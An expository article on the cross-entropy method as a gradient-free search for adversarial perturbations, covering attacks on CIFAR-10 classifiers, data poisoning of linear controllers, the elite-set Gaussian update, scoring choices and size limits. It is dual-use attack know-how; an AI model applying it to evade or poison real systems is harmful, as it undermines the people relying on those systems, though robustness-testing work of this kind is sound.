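# The cross-entropy method for finding adversarial perturbations without gradients

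## Finding a harmful perturbation without gradients

The cross-entropy method maximises a function by repeated random sampling. Attackers and testers use it to search for an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change to a system's input, or to the data behind the system, that makes the system fail. The target may be an image classifier, a language model, a simulated vehicle or a controller fitted to recorded data. The attacker needs a single number measuring the harm each change does, but doesn't need to know the target's inner workings, including the gradients that many other attacks rely on.

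### The problem

Write the perturbation as a vector x of k numbers. The attacker chooses a score S(x), which grows with the harm, and a size limit r, and then tries to solve

maximise S(x) subject to ‖x‖ ≤ r.

Without the limit, the problem would usually be trivial, since anyone can defeat an image classifier by replacing the whole picture. A query is one evaluation of the target on one perturbation. Queries take time or cost money, so the attacker also wants to make few.

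The symbol ‖x‖ stands for a norm, a measure of the size of a vector. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest entry in absolute value. In an image of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1, a change of 0.1 to every number has an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of about 5.5, while a change of 1 to a single number has a norm of 1 on both measures. The first change is therefore smaller than the second under the L∞ norm but larger under the L2 norm.

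Images of that size come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that returns a probability for each class. They let the attacker change every colour value by at most r, which is an L∞ limit. If p(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class after the change, their score has the form

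S(x) = −log p(x) − w‖x‖₂²,

where the second term, with weight w, is a penalty on the squared L2 norm. Leaving the penalty aside, the score is 0.11 when the classifier gives the correct class 90 per cent and 2.30 when it gives it 10 per cent. The attack succeeds once another class overtakes the correct one. The score is a smooth stand-in for that event, and an attacker can raise it a good deal without changing the classifier's answer.

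The perturbation may also be a change to a dataset. An engineer runs a machine for T time steps, records its state (n numbers at each step) and the control signal sent to it (m numbers), and computes a controller from the recording. An attacker who can edit the recording beforehand may change every number in it, so that k = Tm + (T + 1)n. Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, worked with four state variables, one control input and 200 steps, which gives k = 1,004. With D for the recording, the attacker's problem has two levels:

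S(x) = A(c(x)), where c(x) is the controller c that minimises L(D + x, c).

Here L is the loss that the engineer minimises, and A is the attacker's gain from the resulting controller, for instance a measure of how unstable it leaves the machine. Russo capped the L2 norm of the change to the states at a fixed fraction of the norm of the recorded states, and did the same for the control signal.

### Why gradients may be missing

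The gradient of S is the vector of its k partial derivatives, and it points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. For a neural network, computing the gradient takes about as much computation as computing the score, but the attacker needs the network's weights to do it. Attacks that use inside information such as the weights are called white-box, and attacks that use only the target's outputs are called black-box.

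An attacker cannot compute gradients through a remote service that keeps its weights private and returns only answers. A simulator may be closed software, or its outcome may jump (a vehicle hits the barrier or misses it), in which case a derivative is of little help even where one exists. When the victim retrains on the altered data, the perturbation affects the score only through a complete fitting run, so the attacker would have to differentiate through that run, which is sometimes feasible. The victim in Russo's paper fits its model by least squares, which has an explicit formula, and Russo also computed attacks with solvers that use derivatives. The cross-entropy method is one option among several against that victim. The case for it is stronger where the engineer's fitting software is closed or involves trial and error.

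An attacker without the gradient can estimate it from queries by altering one entry of x slightly, noting how the score changes, and repeating this for each entry. Estimating a single gradient this way takes 3,073 queries for a CIFAR-10 image. Zarzecki and Arabas report that a later technique, which estimates the gradient from random samples, needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries. Much black-box work thus uses random sampling, whether or not the attacker uses the samples to approximate a gradient.

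An attacker can learn the most from queries that return a score for every candidate perturbation, because the attacker can then rank all the candidates, including those that failed. Some services return only the winning label. Almost every candidate near the original input then gets the same label, so the attacker has no useful way to rank them. The Boundary Attack, which Zarzecki and Arabas describe among the label-only methods, deals with this by starting from a large perturbation that already changes the label and taking a random walk along the boundary between the two labels.

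With a third kind of access, the attacker learns only the final outcome of each run. In *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005) study this case in a setting without an attacker, where a program learns a route through a maze of 20 × 20 cells. Moves sometimes fail at random, so the same choices can earn different total rewards on different runs. A search can work from those totals alone, but De Boer and colleagues found it much faster to score each choice by the reward that came after it. Using this finer scoring, they found the target within 5 to 10 rounds of 1,000 runs each. An attacker who sees only the final outcome can't score choices this way.

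### The Gaussian

The attacker draws candidates from a Gaussian distribution. In one dimension this is the bell curve, with a mean μ at its centre and a standard deviation that measures its spread; the variance is the square of the standard deviation. For vectors of k numbers the mean is itself a vector, and a k × k table, the covariance matrix Σ, takes the place of the variance. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry of x. The number in row i and column j is the average of (xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ), which is positive if the two entries tend to lie above their means together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The density at x is proportional to

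exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

so that points of equal density form ellipses around μ, or their counterparts in more dimensions.

The axes of these ellipses are the eigenvectors of Σ, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the draws along its axis. Suppose that k = 2, both variances are 5 and the off-diagonal number is 4. The eigenvalues are then 9 and 1, so the standard deviation is 3 along the diagonal on which both entries rise together and 1 across it. The cloud of draws is three times as long as it is wide, which cannot be worked out from the two variances alone. When the largest eigenvalue is close to zero, the Gaussian has shrunk almost to a point, and further draws will be nearly identical.

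A Gaussian can produce perturbations of any size, so the attacker has to rescale, clip or penalise candidates that exceed the size limit. For example, if the mean is zero and the covariance is the identity matrix (variance 1 in every entry, no correlation between entries), a draw of 1,004 numbers has an L2 norm of about 32, whatever the value of r.

### The method and its origin

In the cross-entropy method, the attacker starts with a Gaussian search distribution wide enough to cover the perturbations worth trying. The attacker draws N candidates from it and queries the target once on each. The N_e best-scoring candidates form the elite set. The attacker computes the mean and covariance of the elite set and moves those of the search distribution towards them. The attacker repeats the sampling and updating until the distribution has shrunk nearly to a point or the query limit is reached, then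 keeps the best candidate found.

De Boer and colleagues give a small example that uses coin flips instead of a Gaussian. A black box hides a string of ten zeros and ones and returns the number of positions that match in each submitted string. They drew 50 strings per round and refitted the ten coin probabilities to the best tenth, called the elite set. The worst score in the elite set rose from 7 to 9 to 10, and after three rounds, or 150 queries, the probabilities had settled on the hidden string. They point out in a footnote that someone who knows how the score works can find the string in eleven queries by submitting the string of all zeros and the ten strings with a single one. The method doesn't use such structure, so it applies to almost any target but wastes queries on easy ones.

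With a Gaussian the procedure can also get past a poor peak that would trap a gradient method. Kroese, Porotsky and Rubinstein, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Continuous Multi-extremal Optimization*, use the one-dimensional score

S(x) = e^(−(x−2)²) + 0.8 e^(−(x+2)²),

which has its highest peak near 2 and a lower one near −2. Anyone who follows the gradient uphill from −6 stops at the lower peak. Kroese and colleagues started from a Gaussian centred on −6 with a standard deviation of 100, drew 100 candidates per round, kept 10, and arrived at 2. Attack problems do seem to have many peaks: when Zarzecki and Arabas repeated a simple local search on the same image with different random seeds, it ended in different perturbations of different quality. A wide start is no guarantee, though. De Boer and colleagues say plainly that the method can still settle on a local optimum.

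The method grew out of work on very small probabilities. *Optimization of computer simulation models with rare events* (Rubinstein, 1997) dealt with simulations in which the event of interest almost never occurs. The tutorial illustrates the difficulty with a network of five links of random length, in which the shortest route between two points exceeds a length of 2 about 1.3 times in 100,000. De Boer and colleagues needed 100 million plain simulations and well over an hour and a half of computing to estimate this probability with a relative error of 3 per cent. A known remedy is importance sampling, which draws from an altered distribution under which the event is common and weights each draw to correct for the alteration. The hard part is finding a good altered distribution. They found one in rounds of 1,000 draws, each time refitting the distribution to the draws whose shortest routes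 were longest. The length reached by the top tenth rose from 0.575 to 2 in five rounds. A final simulation of 100,000 weighted draws then gave the same accuracy in three seconds.

The same procedure can be used for optimisation. A very high score is a rare event under a broad starting distribution, so a procedure that makes rare events common will also produce perturbations with high scores. The weights, which correct for moving away from the starting distribution, are no longer needed because that distribution was arbitrary. Rubinstein (1999), in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Combinatorial and Continuous Optimization*, adapted the procedure in this way. He also replaced minimum variance, the earlier criterion for choosing the distribution, with cross-entropy, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The refitting rule follows from this new criterion.

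The 1999 version for continuous problems differs considerably from the one attackers use now. Rubinstein used a Boltzmann distribution, which favours high scores more strongly as a "temperature" falls, and took the mode, or highest point, of a distribution such as the beta as his answer. De Boer and colleagues set out the general method in 2005, mainly for discrete problems. Kroese and colleagues used the form with a Gaussian and an elite set, giving each entry of x its own mean and variance and leaving out the correlations. Russo's version fits the full covariance matrix.

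### What a failed search shows

Testing whether a system is robust requires knowing the maximum of S over all perturbations within the size limit. A search yields the score of the best candidate found, which is a lower bound on that maximum. One successful candidate proves that the system is vulnerable. If no candidate succeeds, the system may be robust, or the search may have been weak.

A weak search can miss many harmful perturbations that a stronger one would find. Zarzecki and Arabas ran seven search methods, not including the cross-entropy method, against one CIFAR-10 classifier with the same limit (r = 0.2), penalty weight (w = 0.1) and allowance of 500 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds. The weakest method, INFO, changed the classifier's answer on 53.25 per cent of images, while an evolutionary algorithm, GEN, changed it on 97.40 per cent. A tester using only INFO would have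 concluded that nearly half of the images withstand attack. The percentages are all multiples of 1/77, which suggests a sample of only about 77 images, but a difference of 41 successes against 75 is unlikely to be due to chance. All of INFO's successes came at the first count, which suggests that its search added little to its random starting draws.

The results depend on the score as well as the search method. Removing the penalty (w = 0) and changing nothing else lowered GEN's result from 97.40 to 57.14 per cent. With the penalty restored (w = 0.1) and a much tighter limit of r = 0.01, none of the seven methods exceeded 4 per cent. Seven failures are better evidence of robustness than one, but all seven methods used the same class probabilities, and a tester with access to gradients might still succeed.

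## Fitting the Gaussian to the best candidates

The rule for refitting the Gaussian to the elite set can be derived from the rare-event problem. The derivation explains details that would otherwise seem arbitrary, such as the divisor in the covariance.

### From a rare event to a fit

Write f(x; v) for the density of the search distribution at x, where v stands for its parameters, here μ and Σ. Suppose that candidates come from a starting density f(x; u), and fix a level γ. The probability that a candidate scores at least γ is

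ℓ = P(S(x) ≥ γ),

which is tiny if the level is high enough to interest an attacker. De Boer and colleagues begin with the best possible density for estimating ℓ by importance sampling:

g\*(x) = f(x; u)/ℓ where S(x) ≥ γ, and 0 elsewhere.

The density g\* is the starting density f(x; u) restricted to perturbations that score at least γ and rescaled to a total probability of 1. Every draw from g\* has an importance weight f(x; u)/g\*(x) of exactly ℓ, so a single draw would give the probability without error. An attacker would like g\* because every draw from it scores at least γ. But writing g\* down requires knowing ℓ and which perturbations score at least γ, and the attacker is still looking for those perturbations.

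The attacker therefore settles for the Gaussian closest to g\*. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(g, h) = ∫ g(x) log(g(x)/h(x)) dx,

which is zero when the two densities agree and positive otherwise. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order matters. If g is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and h has the same mean and standard deviation 2, D(g, h) is 0.32 and D(h, g) is 0.81. The cross-entropy method puts g\* first. The other order would be useless here: g\* is zero wherever the score is below γ and a Gaussian is positive everywhere, so the divergence would be infinite for every Gaussian. With g\* first, the divergence is large when the Gaussian gives little density to a region that g\* covers. The best fit therefore stretches over all the high-scoring regions, even if poor perturbations lie between them.

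The logarithm of the ratio splits the divergence into two parts:

D(g\*, f(·; v)) = ∫ g\*(x) log g\*(x) dx − ∫ g\*(x) log f(x; v) dx.

Only the second integral contains v, so the attacker minimises the divergence by maximising that integral. *Cross-Entropy Method Variants for Optimization* (2020) uses "cross-entropy" only for the second integral with its minus sign, while De Boer and colleagues use it for the whole divergence. The two quantities differ by a constant, so minimising either gives the same fit.

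Putting the formula for g\* into the second integral gives

(1/ℓ) ∫ f(x; u) log f(x; v) dx, taken over all x with S(x) ≥ γ.

The unknown ℓ is now a constant factor in front, and it has no effect on which v is best. The integral is an average under the starting density, which the attacker can estimate from N candidates drawn from that density. The problem becomes

maximise over v: (1/N) ∑ log f(xᵢ; v), summed over the candidates with S(xᵢ) ≥ γ.

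The best candidates form the elite set. Maximising the sum of their log-densities also maximises the product of their densities, so the solution is the Gaussian under which they would have been most probable as independent draws. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, and De Boer and colleagues note that their update is the usual estimate applied to the elite set alone. *CEopt* (2024), which describes a MATLAB package for the method, gives the same estimate but reverses the inequality that selects the elite set, because the package minimises.

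De Boer and colleagues give an example small enough to write out the ideal density. The task is to split five points into two groups so that the links between the groups have the largest total weight. There are 16 possible splits, all equally likely under the starting distribution. The best split scores 28 and the next best 26. With γ = 26, ℓ is 2/16 and g\* gives probability ½ to each of these two splits. They differ only in where the third point goes, so the best-fitting coin probabilities are ½ for that point and 0 or 1 for the others. A second round with γ = 28 makes the third point's probability 0 or 1 as well. The probabilities are computed exactly, so this example has no sampling error.

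With real samples, the sum is informative only if some candidates reach γ. According to De Boer and colleagues, if the probability of reaching γ is below about 1 in 100,000, nearly all the terms are zero for samples of moderate size. The attacker avoids this problem by choosing γ after seeing the scores. In each round, γ is set to the elite threshold, which is the lowest score among the N_e best candidates. This threshold tends to rise as the search distribution improves.

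Minimising variance, Rubinstein's earlier criterion, would also give an update, but De Boer and colleagues say it generally requires complicated numerical optimisation in every round. By contrast, *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* (2020) describes the cross-entropy problem as generally concave and differentiable, with explicit solutions for a class of distributions that includes the Gaussian.

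### Why the weights disappear

In rare-event estimation, later rounds draw from an altered density f(x; w), although the probability of interest still belongs to f(x; u). Each term in the sum then needs a weight, the likelihood ratio

W(x) = f(x; u)/f(x; w).

In the network example, u holds the average lengths of the five links. These averages are properties of the network, so an estimate without weights would apply to a different network.

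In optimisation, where the starting distribution is arbitrary, De Boer and colleagues redefine the problem after each round by replacing the starting distribution with the current search distribution. The densities in the numerator and denominator of W are then the same, so W = 1 for every candidate.

Keeping the weights would slow the search by favouring candidates near the starting Gaussian. Suppose the starting Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the current one has moved to mean 3 with the same spread. The weight of a candidate at x is then exp(4.5 − 3x), which is 0.22 at x = 2 and 0.00055 at x = 4. An elite candidate at x = 2 would therefore count about 400 times as much as one at x = 4, even if the one at x = 4 had the higher score.

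Dropping the weights makes the variance shrink from round to round, even when the score gives no reason to prefer one successful point to another. Suppose the score is 1 between −1 and 1 and 0 elsewhere, and the search starts from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. On average over very large samples, a weighted fit to the successful draws has a variance of 0.29 in every round, while the variance of an unweighted fit falls from 0.29 to 0.21 to 0.17 and keeps falling. This is acceptable for an attacker who wants a single good perturbation, but it also contributes to premature convergence, in which the distribution narrows to a point before the search has found a good one.

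### The elite mean and covariance

The logarithm of the Gaussian density is

log f(x; μ, Σ) = constant − ½ log det Σ − ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where det Σ, the determinant, is the product of the eigenvalues. The second term favours a narrow Gaussian and the third a wide one, and the best fit balances them. In one dimension the sum over the elite set is, apart from a constant,

−N_e log σ − ∑ (xⱼ − μ)²/(2σ²).

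Its derivative with respect to μ is zero when μ is the average of the elite candidates. The derivative with respect to σ is −N_e/σ + ∑ (xⱼ − μ)²/σ³, which is zero when σ² is the average squared deviation. The same calculation for vectors gives

μ̂ = (1/N_e) ∑ xⱼ

Σ̂ = (1/N_e) ∑ (xⱼ − μ̂)(xⱼ − μ̂)ᵀ,

with both sums over the elite set. All elite candidates count equally, so the scores affect the fit only through the selection.

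Dividing by N_e, rather than the N_e − 1 usually taught in statistics courses, makes the sample covariance too small on average, because deviations from the sample's own mean are a little smaller than deviations from the true mean. The expected result is (N_e − 1)/N_e times the covariance of the distribution behind the sample. With Russo's five elite candidates the factor is 0.8, so the variances are on average 20 per cent too small. The bias compounds over rounds. If the scores were pure noise, the elite set would be a random selection of the candidates and the search distribution should keep its spread, but after ten rounds without smoothing the expected variance would be 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, of its starting value. With 100 elite candidates it would still be 90 per cent.

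The elite mean and variance are the exact maximum likelihood estimates for an ordinary Gaussian. Kroese and colleagues use the same formulas when they discard candidates outside a permitted box, which amounts to sampling from a truncated Gaussian, and *CEopt* uses a truncated Gaussian as its worked example. The formulas only approximate the maximum likelihood estimates in this case, because the density of a truncated Gaussian contains a scaling factor that depends on μ and σ. The approximation is good while most of the untruncated Gaussian lies inside the box.

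### The complete loop

Russo sets out the Gaussian version with the full covariance matrix. The algorithm needs nine inputs.

| Input | Meaning | Russo's setting |
|---|---|---|
| μ₀ | mean of the first search distribution | 0, meaning no change to the data |
| Σ₀ | covariance of the first search distribution | identity matrix |
| S | score, at one query per candidate | a measure of the errors left by the victim's fit |
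| N | candidates per iteration | 50 |
| N_e | candidates in the elite set | 5 (ρ = 0.1) |
| M | largest number of iterations | 500 |
| α | smoothing factor, the weight on the new fit | 0.5 |
| λ | regulariser, added to the diagonal of the fitted covariance | 0.001 |
| ε | stopping threshold for the largest eigenvalue | 1.5 |

Starting from t = 0, the attacker repeats these steps at most M times:

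1. Sample: draw N candidates from the Gaussian with mean μₜ and covariance Σₜ.
2. Score: query the target once on each candidate and record the best candidate so far.
3. Select: keep the N_e candidates with the highest scores.
4. Fit: compute the elite mean μ̂ₜ and the elite covariance Σ̂ₜ.
5. Smooth the mean: μₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)μₜ + αμ̂ₜ.
6. Add λ to the diagonal and smooth the covariance: Σₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)Σₜ + α(Σ̂ₜ + λI), where I is the identity matrix.
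7. Test: stop if the largest eigenvalue of Σₜ₊₁ is at most ε.

The attacker then returns the best candidate found in any iteration, including early ones. Russo states the test in terms of the largest singular value, which equals the largest eigenvalue for a covariance matrix. At these settings, a run that never passes the test uses 500 × 50 = 25,000 queries.

Smoothing keeps part of the old distribution, so one unlucky elite set can't replace it entirely. The regulariser λ keeps some variance in every direction. Because Russo adds λ before smoothing, each iteration adds only αλ = 0.0005 to the diagonal of the covariance. None of these steps enforces the size limit r.

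### One iteration by hand

Take a perturbation of two numbers and the score

S(x) = 60 − (x₁ − 4)² − (x₂ − 3)²,

which has its maximum of 60 at (4, 3). The attacker sees only the scores. The search starts at μ₀ = (0, 0) with variance 4 in each entry and no correlation, and uses N = 10, N_e = 3, α = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. To keep the arithmetic simple, the candidates are whole numbers.

| Candidate | x₁ | x₂ | (x₁ − 4)² | (x₂ − 3)² | Score | Elite |
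|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 42 | |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 36 | 4 | 20 | |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 58 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | 16 | 36 | 8 | |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 56 | yes |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | 25 | 16 | 19 | |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 47 | yes |
| 8 | −3 | 0 | 49 | 9 | 2 | |
| 9 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 25 | 31 | |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 4 | 40 | |

The elite threshold is 47. The elite mean is

μ̂ = ((3 + 2 + 1)/3, (2 + 3 + 1)/3) = (2, 2),

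and the deviations of candidates 3, 5 and 7 from it are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The entries of the elite covariance follow:

- variance of x₁: (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.667
- variance of x₂: (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.667
- covariance: (1 × 0 + 0 × 1 + (−1) × (−1))/3 = 0.333

Division by N_e − 1 = 2 would have given 1, 1 and 0.5.

The smoothed mean lies halfway between the old mean and the elite mean, at μ₁ = (1, 1). Each variance becomes 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (0.667 + 0.1) = 2.383, and the covariance becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.333 = 0.167. The eigenvalues of Σ₁ are 2.383 + 0.167 = 2.55 and 2.383 − 0.167 = 2.22. The larger eigenvalue is far above 0.05, so the search continues. The score at the centre of the search distribution has risen from 35 to 47, and the best candidate so far is (3, 2), with a score of 58.

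The positive covariance happens to stretch the Gaussian roughly towards the maximum, but three points are too few to estimate the shape reliably. If candidate 7 had been at (1, 3), it would have scored 51 and stayed in the elite set, but the fitted covariance would have been −0.333.

The order of fitting and smoothing also affects the Gaussian's shape. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) compares the smoothed update with a rule that first blends the old distribution with the elite set and then fits a Gaussian to the blend. Both rules give the same mean, but the blend's covariance contains an extra term, α(1 − α)(μ̂ − μ)(μ̂ − μ)ᵀ, because the old distribution and the elite set have different means. Here the term adds 0.25 × 2 × 2 = 1 to every entry of Σ₁. The larger eigenvalue rises from 2.55 to 4.55 and the smaller stays at 2.22, so the Gaussian remains long in the direction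 the mean has just moved. The cross-entropy method smooths the mean and covariance separately, so its covariance lacks this extra spread in the direction of the move.

### Two peaks and a wide start

In the two-peak example, Kroese and colleagues started with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 100, kept 10 of 100 candidates per round, and still reached the higher peak near 2 instead of the lower one near −2. They set α = 0.7 and stopped when the standard deviation fell below 0.05.

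A rough calculation with average numbers of draws shows how the search gets past the lower peak. In the first round, about 0.4 candidates fall on each unit of length near the origin, so the ten best span about 25 units, from −12.5 to 12.5. Their mean is near 0 and their standard deviation is about 7. After smoothing, the search distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 100 = 35. In the second round, the ten best lie between about −4.4 and 4.4, and the search distribution's standard deviation drops to 12 after smoothing.

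The third elite set is split almost evenly between the two peaks. The Gaussian fitted to it covers both peaks and the low-scoring region between them, because of the order of the arguments in the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the fourth round, about seven of the ten best candidates are near 2, because the region above any given score is wider around the higher peak. In the fifth, the elite threshold rises above 0.8, the height of the lower peak, so the elite set no longer includes candidates near −2 and the Gaussian narrows around 2. An actual run will vary, but starting with a wide Gaussian makes it likely that the attacker samples both peaks before the distribution becomes too narrow to cover both.

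A narrow starting Gaussian nearly removes that chance. With a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2, only about one draw in 740 falls above zero, on the side of the higher peak. The first elite set would usually contain only candidates around −2 and below, and the search would most probably end near −2.

Kroese and colleagues report that the starting mean hardly matters if the starting standard deviation is large enough. For a search on an interval from l to r, they suggest a standard deviation of 5(r − l), which is 100 for the interval from −10 to 10. The standard deviation can also be too large, because in double-precision arithmetic this score rounds to zero at distances of more than about 27 from both peaks. With a standard deviation of 100, about 23 of the first 100 candidates score above zero, enough to fill the elite set. With 300, only about 8 do, and the remaining places go to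 candidates tied at zero.

The program Kroese and colleagues print for the example differs from the run they describe. It starts with a standard deviation of 10, doesn't smooth, stops at 10⁻⁸ and divides by N_e − 1. Their smoothing rule averages standard deviations, whereas Russo's averages covariances. In the first round of the example, their rule gives a new standard deviation of 35, while averaging the variances with the same α would give 55. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* notes that, in general, the smoothed update depends on how one parameterizes the distribution. This dependence disappears at α = 1, where the new fit completely replaces the old distribution.

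An attacker with a tight size limit can't simply follow the advice to start with a wide Gaussian. If every entry of x has to stay between −0.2 and 0.2, the suggested standard deviation is 2, and only 8 per cent of the draws for a single entry fall inside the limit. For an image of 3,072 numbers, practically every candidate would break the limit, and the attacker would have to alter it before scoring it.

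## Scoring candidates and choosing the elite

The attacker controls which candidates join the elite set by choosing how to score them, how to enforce the limit on perturbation size, and how many to keep.

### Scores for classifiers

The log-probability score is the first term of the CIFAR-10 score above, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class y. Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021), in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, used this score against three image classifiers. When they wanted one particular wrong class t, they maximised log p_t and ignored the correct class. The margin score is

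S(x) = max p_j − p_y, with the maximum over all classes j other than y.

It is positive exactly when the classifier answers wrongly.

The two scores can rank candidates differently. For example, if candidate A gives the correct class a probability of 40 per cent and one wrong class 45 per cent, the attack succeeds. If candidate B gives the correct class 30 per cent and spreads the other 70 evenly over nine wrong classes, it fails. The log-probability score is 0.92 for A and 1.20 for B, so it ranks B higher even though B fails. The margin score is 0.05 for A and −0.22 for B, so it ranks A higher. With ten classes, a log-probability score below 0.69 (p_y above one half) rules out success, and a score above 2.30 (p_y below one tenth) guarantees it. Between those values, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. With 1,000 classes, the upper value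 rises to 6.91.

The margin score also has a weakness, since it gives little credit to a candidate that makes the correct class less likely without yet favouring any one rival. The worst consequence of the log-probability score is that a misleading ranking can lead to a successful candidate being discarded. Qiu and colleagues avoided this by checking every candidate for success and ending the attack at the first one, though a misleading ranking could still slow the search.

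Outside classification, the attacker often has to score candidates by a proxy for the real goal. Russo's attacker wants the victim to fit a badly wrong model, but computing the model's error requires knowing the true system. The attacker therefore scores the size of the residuals, the part of the data that the fitted model leaves unexplained. But a careful victim would test for large residuals, and Russo found that such a test easily detected the attacks even when the perturbations were limited to a small size.

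Adding a second term to the score, such as the penalty w‖x‖₂² in the CIFAR-10 attacks, requires choosing its weight. If each starting perturbation consists of 3,072 numbers drawn uniformly from between −0.2 and 0.2, the penalty's standard deviation across candidates is 0.07 at w = 0.1 and 6.6 at w = 10. Cutting the correct class's probability from 90 to 10 per cent changes the score by only 2.2. At w = 10, the first elite set would therefore contain mostly the shortest perturbations, regardless of their effect on the classifier. Zarzecki and Arabas report that raising w from 0.1 to 10 or 100 brought no further gain in efficiency.

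### Only the ranks matter

Only the order of the scores matters, because all elite candidates count equally in the fit. Replacing S by S³, e^S or 10S − 7 leaves the order unchanged, so with the same random numbers, every iteration gives the same elite set and the same new Gaussian. Minimising p_y is therefore the same search as maximising −log p_y. Using the margin score gives a different search, because the margin doesn't depend on p_y alone, except when there are only two classes and both scores rank candidates the same way.

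*Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy for Low Effective Dimensionality* (2024) formally states this property for the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), whose behaviour stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the score. CMA-ES is closely related to the cross-entropy method and also samples from a Gaussian that it updates from ranked candidates. The Hessian estimation evolution strategy, another Gaussian search, keeps its behaviour only under transformations of the form at + b with a > 0, according to *Convergence Analysis of the Hessian Estimation Evolution Strategy* (2020).

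De Boer and colleagues suggest a variant of the cross-entropy method that gives up this property by weighting each elite candidate by its score, which they found can speed up the search. In the two-dimensional worked example above, the three elite scores were 58, 56 and 47 and the elite mean was (2, 2). Weighting by score moves the mean slightly, to (2.07, 2.06). If the attacker first subtracts 45 from every score, the weights become 13, 11 and 2 and the mean moves further, to (2.42, 2.35), even though the problem is the same. De Boer and colleagues advise against steeper weights, such as high powers of the score, because the search then settles more easily on a local optimum.

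Weighting candidates by rank keeps the invariance. *Quality Gain Analysis of the Weighted Recombination Evolution Strategy* (2016) proves that, for convex quadratic functions in the limit of many dimensions, the best rank-based weights don't depend on the function's curvature, so an attacker could fix them in advance.

### Ties

When the attacker sees only the predicted label, S is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise, so most candidates tie. If one candidate in 1,000 succeeds, a sample of 50 contains a success only about 5 per cent of the time, and in every other iteration all 50 candidates score 0. Rounding can also cause ties, because a service that reports probabilities to two decimals may return 1.00 for every candidate near the original image.

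When all 50 candidates tie, the update depends on how the elite set is defined. De Boer and colleagues include every candidate with S ≥ γ, so all 50 enter and the mean moves only a little. A program that always keeps exactly five takes an arbitrary five. For k = 1,004 and a standard Gaussian, the average of five arbitrary draws lies about 14 from the old mean, compared with 4.5 for the average of all 50, and neither move carries any information. *MBRL-Lib* (2021), which describes a software library for reinforcement learning, gives a formula that mixes the two definitions, summing over every candidate that reaches the threshold but dividing by the fixed elite count. Taken literally, the formula would return ten times the average in a 50-way tie with five elites.

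Sorting can also introduce a bias. A program that sorts (score, candidate) pairs may break ties by the first entry of x. If all candidates tie, the top tenth are those with the largest first entries, and the mean of that entry rises by about 1.8 standard deviations per iteration before smoothing.

*The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016), a tutorial on CMA-ES, treats a flat score as a reason to stop and reconsider the objective. An attacker who sees only labels can instead begin with a Gaussian wide enough that a fair share of candidates succeed, rank the successes from shortest to longest, and put all failures below them. Ranking the failures by length as well would be a mistake, because it would pull the search back towards the unaltered input. The attacker can also construct a graded score by adding random noise to each candidate and counting how often the label changes. Twenty noisy copies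 per candidate give a score with 21 levels, but an iteration of 50 candidates then takes 1,000 queries.

### Enforcing the size limit

A vector of k independent standard Gaussian numbers has a length close to √k, because its squared length is a sum of k terms that average 1. At k = 1,004, the length averages about 31.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Although this Gaussian's density is highest at zero, it almost never produces a short perturbation.

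The attacker has several ways to deal with candidates beyond the limit:

| Method | What the attacker scores | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | only permitted draws; the attacker redraws the others | may require an impossible number of draws |
| Clipping or projection | the nearest permitted perturbation | many raw candidates share one corrected version |
| Rescaling to the limit | the perturbation of length r in the same direction | the length of the raw candidate has no effect |
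| Proportional penalty | the raw candidate, less H times the excess | queries go to forbidden candidates |
| Constant penalty | the raw candidate, less a fixed H | no pull back if all candidates are outside |

Rejection uses no queries, since the attacker can measure a candidate without consulting the target, but it works only if the Gaussian roughly matches the limit. With k = 1,004 and unit variances, about one draw in 120 has an L2 norm below 30, and fewer than one in 10 million has a norm below 28. Setting the starting standard deviation to r/√k makes about half the draws acceptable, at least while the mean stays at zero. The problem is much smaller for an L∞ limit with independent entries, because the attacker can redraw each entry separately. This takes about 1.5 draws per entry if the standard deviation equals r and the mean is zero. If the entries are correlated, separate redraws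 would change the correlations.

Kroese and colleagues also use rejection for regions that aren't boxes. They enclose the region in a box, sample from the box and discard the points outside the region. They warn that too large a box leads to too many rejections.

With a penalty, the attacker subtracts H·max(G(x), 0) from the score S(x), where G(x) is the amount by which x exceeds the limit, for instance ‖x‖ − r. (Kroese and colleagues minimise, so they add it.) The constant H must exceed the rate at which S grows beyond the limit. If S(x) = x, the limit is 1 and H = 0.5, the penalised score beyond the limit is 0.5x + 0.5, which keeps rising, so the search keeps moving further past the limit. With H = 2, the maximum is at the limit. Kroese and colleagues used H = 1,000 for most of their tests on a ten-dimensional function with various constraints, and repeated runs gave consistent answers.

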